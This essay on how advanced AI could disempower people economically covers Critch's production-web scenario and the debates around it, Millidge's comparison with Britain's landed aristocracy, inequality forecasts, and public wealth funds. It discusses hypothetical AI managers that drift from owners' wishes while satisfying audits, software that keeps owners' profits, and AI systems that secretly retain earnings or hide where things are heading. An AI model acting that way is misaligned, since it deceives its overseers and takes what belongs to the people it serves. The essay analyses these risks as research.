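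Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. In the fastest version, decentralized autonomous organizations run the web, and their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year. He thinks the ending hardly depends on who does what, because competitive pressure pushes the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up because the others keep going. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier name, the "ascended economy", for a network of companies that runs without people.

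Pueyo's firms outgrow the ones that pay people, so the human residual claim shrinks. In Critch's story, people may still hold every share, and all distributed profit could ultimately go to them. But their claim becomes worthless because nobody can make the companies honor it.

### Why would a company want production for its own sake?

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what the people it works for want. In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would come to value production for its own sake. Competition makes companies produce and save a lot, but it does the same to people, and a baker who works sixty hours a week still wants the money for something. Christiano thought that if the software in charge pursued only production, someone who wanted production for other purposes had probably handed control to a system that pursued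 nothing else. That would be an ordinary failure to align one AI system with one owner. Drexler doubted that companies aim to benefit shareholders even now.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as 1. He noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1.

In the example, nobody ever corrects the errors, but the answer depends on whether reviews continue. Suppose an AI manager makes 1,000 decisions a year, and each one preserves 99.99% of what the owners want. After a year, about 90% is left. If the board fully restores the manager once a year, the share never falls below that level. If nobody reviews the manager for a century, 0.005% is left.

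Critch expects boards to give up meeting with their automated chief executives. In his account, the chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that it will serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop.

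These invented figures for two rival bakery chains show what each result is worth to the first chain's human owners in the long run. The second chain faces the same choice.

| Thousands of dollars | Rival reviews its AI manager | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reviews its AI manager | 100 | 40 |
| First chain doesn't | 120 | 60 |

Whatever the rival does, the first chain's owners gain 20 by dropping the reviews. Both boards reason this way, so each ends up with 60 when it could have had 100. An agreement to keep the reviews would help both, but Critch suggests that antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on, could prevent it.

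Christiano disagreed that the managers in this account were nearly aligned. To him, a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants was a central example of misalignment. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and doesn't return them when you ask. He thought an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. Another commenter expected many automated executives to do this at once and then broker a deal between their companies.

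Both sides agreed that a loyal AI system isn't automatically good at bargaining. They disagreed about whether the companies' failure to reach a deal could do this much damage if each company had a loyal manager. A third commenter traced part of the dispute to how much work the reviews take. If a few people can check a system in two days, a system that drifts between checks is only slightly misaligned, and the board can fix it. But if each check takes a large part of the work that went into training the system, the problem is much closer to the one Christiano described.

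### Investing now and paying later

Critch and Christiano both expected competition to push firms to invest as efficiently as they could. Christiano pointed out that this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A firm loyal to its owners can buy the same machines as its rivals for as long as it needs to and pay the owners afterwards, like the bakery chain that waited a century.

He cited an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman about colonizing space. Shulman imagines one civilization that wants worthwhile lives and another that only wants to expand as fast as possible. He thinks the first would be almost as competitive, because it could also expand at nearly full speed and postpone most of the worthwhile living until it had arrived.

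Critch still expected entities that want only more resources to beat those that want something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano asked why they would win if people who want other things can also invest for influence. Critch replied that the easiest way for people to gain influence would often be to copy the power-seeking companies or buy into them. This would create more such companies, which would cooperate easily because they all wanted the same simple thing. They would also have a reason to hide where this was leading.

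Christiano noted that this reply doesn't explain why power-seeking companies would be ahead in the first place. He also doubted that they would cooperate so well. A widget maker that gave its best ideas to foreign rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the generous ones. Critch countered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. The bakery and the mill could both gain from such an agreement, because when each adds its own large markup, the bread becomes too expensive and both lose sales. But two firms owned by people can make the same agreement just as easily.

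### How much growth human spending costs

Christiano's third question was how much a firm loses by serving people at all. Suppose two firms each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays its owners 20% of its profit and grows by 8% a year, while the other reinvests all its profit and grows by 10%. After 50 years the second firm is 2.5 times the size of the first.

| Part of profit paid out | Yearly growth | How many times larger a firm that pays nothing is after 50 years | After 200 years |
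|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 11,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 39 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 1.05 | 1.2 |

At a payout of 1%, the gap after 50 years is less than 5%. Christiano gave a similar example in which everyone else saves 99% of their income and he saves 95%. He said his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy was 10,000 times larger. With the table's compounding, the fall is closer to a third. He added that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

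The table compares firms, but people are better or worse off according to what they own in all firms together. Suppose people own firms worth W, which earn rW in a year and pay dividends of D. People spend C and use the remaining D − C to buy new shares. At the end of the year they own

(W + rW − D) + (D − C) = (1 + r)W − C

Dividends don't change owners' wealth if they reinvest them, as in Miller and Modigliani's argument. If firms worth 1,000 earn 100 and pay out 20, and the owners spend 1 and reinvest 19, the owners have 1,080 in the old firms and 19 in new shares. They would have the same total of 1,099 if the firms had paid out only the 1 they spent. Taxes on dividends would reduce this total a little. So a firm that pays out 20% of its profit can shrink relative to its rivals while its owners lose almost nothing. People fall behind a rival that never spends only through their own consumption,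 at a speed that depends on the share of their wealth they consume.

That share can fall over time. Suppose people and a rival each start with 1,000 and earn 10% a year. The people keep spending 20 a year as they get richer, and the rival spends nothing. After 50 years the people own about 94,000 and the rival about 117,000. The rival can never get more than a quarter ahead, because a fund of 200 covers the people's spending forever and they can invest the other 800 exactly as the rival invests its 1,000.

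This result depends on prices. If the food and heating that people need become 5% more expensive every year, the fund has to be 400. At 8%, it has to be 1,000, which is everything people own. Pueyo's reply to Bostrom is therefore stronger than his argument about payout. People who compete with machines for energy or land may have to spend more and more to consume the same amount.

Whether people can live on their capital also depends on who owns it. A family with no wages that spends 20,000 dollars a year needs 200,000 dollars earning 10% to live on the income alone. A family with 150,000 dollars earns only 15,000 in the first year and, at the same spending, runs out of money in the fifteenth. Most American families own much less stock than that. In this example, humanity as a whole could easily afford to live on its capital while most families went broke, unless somebody shared out the income.

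Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some families are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980, in which everyone else ends up living on wages. An AI owner that never wanted to consume would be more patient than any family, and in a fully automated economy people would have no wages to live on. But the theorem describes only the long-run outcome, and the table suggests that reaching it could take thousands of years if people consume little of their wealth. AI owners that began with 1% of all capital would need about 5,000 years to reach half if people spent 1% of their profit, and about 250 years if people spent 20%.

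### When ignoring people earns more

The calculations so far assume that everyone earns the same return. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worried about an earlier period in which companies or countries that cared less about human values would move faster. If regular reviews cut a firm's return from 10% to 9%, a firm that still earned 10% would be 1.6 times as large after 50 years. If unsupervised firms earned 20% while supervised ones earned 10%, the factor would be 78. Differences in return can easily matter more than the small cost of human consumption.

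People could own the faster firms and earn the higher return, as long as the software eventually handed over the money. Suppose supervised firms earn 10% a year and unsupervised firms earn 12%, but each year the owners of one unsupervised firm in a hundred lose their claim for good because the software keeps everything. An investor who spreads her money over many unsupervised firms still earns about 10.9% on average, so she has a reason to switch.

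If every investor does this for 50 years and reinvests all the gains, people end up about 50% richer than they would have been with supervised firms. But by then software owns about 40% of the capital, and that part keeps growing. This happens without anyone making a mistake or any firm falling behind because it paid dividends. The example also assumes that firms fail independently. If they all ran copies of the same software, they might all fail in the same year, and people would have a 40% chance of losing everything within 50 years.

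### What each side has to assume

Pueyo's argument requires ownerless firms that already have capital. A firm that reinvests every dollar still belongs to its human owners, and so does its growth. Competition doesn't make it ownerless. Its owners have to give it away, as Danish founders did, or lose it, as in the example above. The argument also requires that people keep spending a large part of their wealth, or that the price of what they need keeps rising, and that governments don't interfere. His comparison of shareholders to parasites seems to me the weakest part, because shareholders, unlike parasites, can at least vote or go to court.

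Christiano's argument depends on owners still being able to collect their money. They lose nothing by waiting if courts enforce their claims and the software hands over the money when asked, but he didn't take it for granted that the software would. He expected many boards to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that looked good in audits, so ordinary commercial pressure might not be enough to fix them. A week after Critch's post, he published a similar failure story. Rohin Shah, who summarized both stories for a newsletter on AI alignment, thought that each required failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one, and Critch agreed with him.

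Critch's argument requires that firms keep their advantage from ignoring people and that boards can't easily correct drift. One commenter thought he overestimated how efficient markets are, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines end up making only machines even though people own everything, which gives the idea of drift some formal support. The model also partly answers Christiano's first question, since nobody has to hand control to a system whose goal is production. The answer is only partial because the owners in the model can respond only to prices. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the worry about gradual drift from companies to culture and government.

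Shulman joined the exchange to argue that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy, and they regulate companies over much smaller dangers than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, he argued, leaders would learn what was coming, and only a handful of them would have to agree to stop it. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3%.

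Shulman's argument is convincing when leaders can see a danger and know when it will arrive, but less so for the early years of Critch's story. In those years the companies are giving away houses, and a government that tried to shut the companies down would be taking those houses from its voters.

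## The landed aristocracy as a precedent for humans living on capital income

If the companies in Critch's production web stay loyal and people keep every share, humanity would live much as landowners once did, on property that others put to work. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this wouldn't keep people in charge for long. His example is Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state but was a minor player or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years.

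### Why owning the old capital wasn't enough

Millidge begins with the form that capital takes. Before the Industrial Revolution it was mostly farmland, which had fairly predictable yields. Factories and railways were riskier but earned much more, and their owners could build more of them, while the supply of land was essentially fixed. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power or the AI systems themselves. Owners of existing capital would have to switch to kinds they don't understand.

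Trammell and Patel make a similar point about houses in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on inequality after full automation. Houses account for about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy.

Owning a little of everything is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to do. Early British factories were mostly family firms or partnerships, so a landowner could not easily buy into the cotton industry. Today's index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Some new firms also need so little money that their founders keep most of the shares.

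Millidge's next reason is that owners could capture all the gains from their capital only if they had a monopoly and knew exactly what each customer could pay. Suppose a landowner has two similar fields beside a river. A farmer could earn 100 pounds a year from one after costs, and the landowner, who knows farming, charges him nearly all of it. A mill owner could earn 1,000 pounds from the other, but the landowner does not know what a mill earns and her neighbor also has a field to let, so she gets 120 pounds and the mill owner keeps 880. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital from the gains that owners fail to capture.

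If newcomers gain 1% of all wealth in each round of growth, the old owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of the new value today. If they lost 50% a round, their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Both calculations assume that no wealth flows back to the old owners, but in Britain some did.

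His last reason is that managers know more than owners and care more about their own firm. Investors can usually prevent the worst abuses but not much else. With AI managers, people might lose practical control long before their shares shrank.

### What happened in Britain

Piketty and Zucman, in *Capital Is Back* (2014), estimate that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700. Its share had fallen to well under a tenth by 1910 and is under 2% today. Total wealth was still around seven years of national income in 1910, as it had been in 1700, because houses, factories, railways and foreign investments had replaced farmland.

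Landowners kept their lead in wealth long after land had become less important to the economy. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. An official survey in the 1870s showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Rubinstein also found that the new fortunes came more from commerce and finance, especially in London, than from manufacturing.

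Landowners lasted so long partly because they took part in the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines. Others collected royalties on coal under their fields, sold land to railway companies or developed docks and city streets. This weakens Millidge's first reason a little, since some old capital helped its owners acquire the new kind.

The decline was fast once it began. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, and the price of wheat fell by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Rents fell by roughly a quarter. Prices in general were falling too, but many estates' payments on mortgages and family annuities were fixed. For an estate that collected 10,000 pounds a year in rent and owed 4,000, a quarter off the rent would cut the owner's remaining income from 6,000 pounds to 3,500, a fall of over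 40%.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Expropriating the rich* quotes research by Taylor (2021) showing that, as falling farm prices shrank landed incomes, a significant proportion of male aristocrats married American heiresses, whose large dowries brought new money to old families. People who had fallen behind AI owners couldn't marry into their money, so they would need to get it back through taxes or trade.

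David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the aristocracy's decline from the 1880s and gives politics as much weight as economics. Landowners dominated Parliament in 1846 when it repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had protected their grain. Later reforms gave the vote to most working men, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% after the Second World War. By one well-known estimate, a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, although later historians think the true figure was much smaller.

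Many estates were also under *strict settlement*, a kind of trust that let each heir enjoy the income but not sell the land. This protected estates from spendthrift sons, but until an act of 1882 made selling easier, it also kept families in farmland while better investments appeared elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect the families that come out ahead after automation to be those that can bind their heirs to keep saving. The British example suggests that the trustees would also need to be able to change what the trust owns.

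### Losing the lead without becoming poor

Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich. The Grosvenor family, for example, acquired farmland and marsh on the edge of London through a marriage in 1677. The land became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is now worth around 10 billion pounds. Others replied that people notice the families that kept their wealth and forget those that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

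The best evidence on ordinary wealthy families comes from the economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, who compared the wealth left by 18,869 people with rare surnames who died in England and Wales between 1858 and 2012. Rich families stayed ahead for five generations, despite heavy inheritance taxes in the 20th century. Clark and Cummins estimate that about 70% to 75% of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to each new generation. At 72%, a family with 100 times the typical wealth would still have about 2.4 times the typical wealth five generations later.

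This is consistent with the decline. A class can lose its hold on the economy because everyone else has grown richer, even if its great-grandchildren remain comfortable. The surname study also covers all kinds of rich families, including those of bankers as well as dukes.

Millidge accepts that many aristocrats' descendants live at least as well as they would have without the Industrial Revolution. He would rather be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several centuries ago, because of modern medicine and travel. In his peaceful scenario, people's wealth grows quickly while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. He expects the transition to take decades or even centuries, and thinks people's political power will outlast their economic power.

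The comparison has a large gap because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were also people. The new wealth stayed in human hands, and mill workers eventually gained higher wages and the vote. AI systems could overtake humanity in the same way only if they owned assets themselves or controlled them so firmly that the legal owner didn't matter. Otherwise, any gains that today's owners lost would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies.

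### Wages and spending as ties to people

Kulveit and colleagues think looking only at shares misses most of what makes the economy serve people. People influence it deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose an employer, but they influence it far more without trying, because firms need workers and customers. Wages pay for most of what customers buy, so without wages most of that spending would stop unless people got money some other way.

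If people owned all the capital, they could in principle still buy everything the economy made, since owners would gain whatever workers lost. Firms would still profit by making what people buy, but people's spending would depend entirely on their shares, which they hold very unequally. A family that lives on wages today would have almost no say over what firms produced, much as a person without money hardly counts in Negishi's weighted sum.

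Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. People may be richer than today, and GDP may grow fast, but an increasing share of the economy serves AI operations that mean nothing to anyone. This is roughly what Millidge predicts.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop maintaining the farms and distribution networks that people rely on, because other customers pay better. Markets might become too fast and complicated for people to take part in. Entertainment and other goods produced mostly by computing could stay cheap, so people might not notice the problem at first.

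Britain's landowners mostly suffered a relative loss. Their incomes did fall in the 1880s, but the cause was cheap grain, so they didn't go hungry. Under absolute disempowerment, necessities would instead become more expensive as people's claims shrank.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that turning to the state for help shifts the burden without removing it. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed their taxes, work and military service. A government that taxed AI companies and supported everybody else would need its citizens much less. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their people more easily.

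### When money can buy skill

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) makes the opposite forecast. It argues that money now buys talent badly, because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and often attached to a mission. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. After AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever people can, anyone with enough money could hire copies of a brilliant AI researcher, so newcomers with nothing but ability would stop overtaking the rich.

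This answers part of Millidge's case. Many industrialists grew rich because they had skills that landowners couldn't simply buy. If the landowners had been able to order a thousand competent mill managers, they might well have kept their lead. But Rudolf expects the result to be permanent inequality, and governments with less reason to care about people whose work they don't need.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion by looking at how capital and labor work together. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich save more, the return on capital tends to fall and wages rise. This has limited inequality in the past, and capital has received between 20% and 40% of income. If robots could do all the work, additional robots would remain useful however many there were, so capital's share would rise toward 100%.

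The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes it is now 0.42. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, the coefficient would rise to about 0.75, its current level for wealth. Trammell and Patel think 0.95 is possible because stocks are much more concentrated than houses. After that, the people who started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk would keep pulling ahead.

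Here is roughly what each forecast takes for granted.

| | Millidge | Rudolf | Trammell and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns capital | AI systems come to own a growing part | people, companies and states | people, who also own the AI systems |
| Who gets ahead by saving | newcomers who reinvest quickly | whoever is rich at the start | the richest and most patient |
| Whom AI systems work for | increasingly themselves | whoever pays for them | the owners they advise |

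Much of the dispute depends on the last row. If AI systems faithfully work for whoever owns them, then the entrepreneurs of the future are property, and a family can pass them on like land. One commenter on Millidge's essay compared this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers, who devoted themselves to enriching them. If AI systems keep some of what they earn, even secretly, the leak Millidge describes begins. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same objection, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero because AI systems would have better information.

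Rudolf worries, as do Trammell and Patel, that a few people will own everything, while Millidge worries that people in general will own very little. Both could happen, one after the other. AI managers could mislead a small group of very rich families more easily than millions of owners, though the families would perhaps also be more attentive.

Labor may not lose its value as completely as either side assumes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that if there are enough very complex tasks that machines can't yet do, people will always have work and wages may rise forever. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* suggests there may be "human-intrinsic" goods. For example, a customer who wants to hear a human singer won't accept a machine, however well it sings. If richer people spent much of their income on such goods, some of the owners' money would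 return to workers as wages.

### Taxes, public funds and a dividend from oil

Millidge would prevent the rival owners from appearing by allowing AI agents that do limited jobs for people, but not ones that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves indefinitely. He thinks companies have little reason to build the second kind, but a reader objected that an agent, like an employee, is worth more if it can pursue long-term goals. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, along with progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to work only for a while, because companies would have strong reasons to get around them and countries that refused them might grow faster.

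Trammell and Patel would tax capital heavily and progressively, and large inheritances most of all, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending. The main difficulty is that capital can move between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests all her returns in the other country, it will have twice as much of her capital as the one that raised its tax after a little over eight years. If she earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Taxing land and other natural resources avoids this problem, but they earn only about 5% of income.

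A public fund would give people shares instead of a tax refund. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms receiving large public research grants, computing or contracts hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. The shares and part of a new levy on automated production would go into a fund that paid every citizen a dividend and supported displaced workers. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders) mentions proposals for a federal fund that holds AI company stock. Schneier and Sanders would turn the companies into public agencies if they failed in the market.

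Alaska has run something like this for over forty years. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property. The fund was worth more than 80 billion dollars in 2025, or over 100,000 dollars per resident. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children. The dividend was 3,284 dollars in 2022 and 1,000 dollars in 2025.

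Paying every American 1,000 dollars a year would cost about 340 billion dollars. A fund that owned 5% of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have received about 6.5 billion dollars from their payouts for 2025, or 19 dollars a person. The fund would need to own more than a fifth of the S&P 500 to cover the full 340 billion from payouts at their 2024 level. Alaska also spends part of its fund's growth, drawing up to 5% of the fund's value each year. A national fund that followed this rule would need about 6.8 trillion dollars. The proposed stakes of 1% to 5% in a limited group of firms would fall far short unless AI made those firms vastly more valuable.

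Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it doesn't have to guess which industry will grow. But it pays no dividend to citizens, and the government has repeatedly refused to let it invest more widely in private companies, where Trammell and Patel expect much of the growth from AI to happen.

Alaskans can't sell their place in the fund, and their claim to a dividend is weaker than a shareholder's. The constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment because the state was short of oil revenue, and residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that lawmakers may decide the amount each year. Walker's successor won office in 2018 on a promise of larger dividends, but the legislature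 still sets the amount annually. Alaskans could at least vote on the matter, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that could make the same cut without needing its people's votes, work or taxes.
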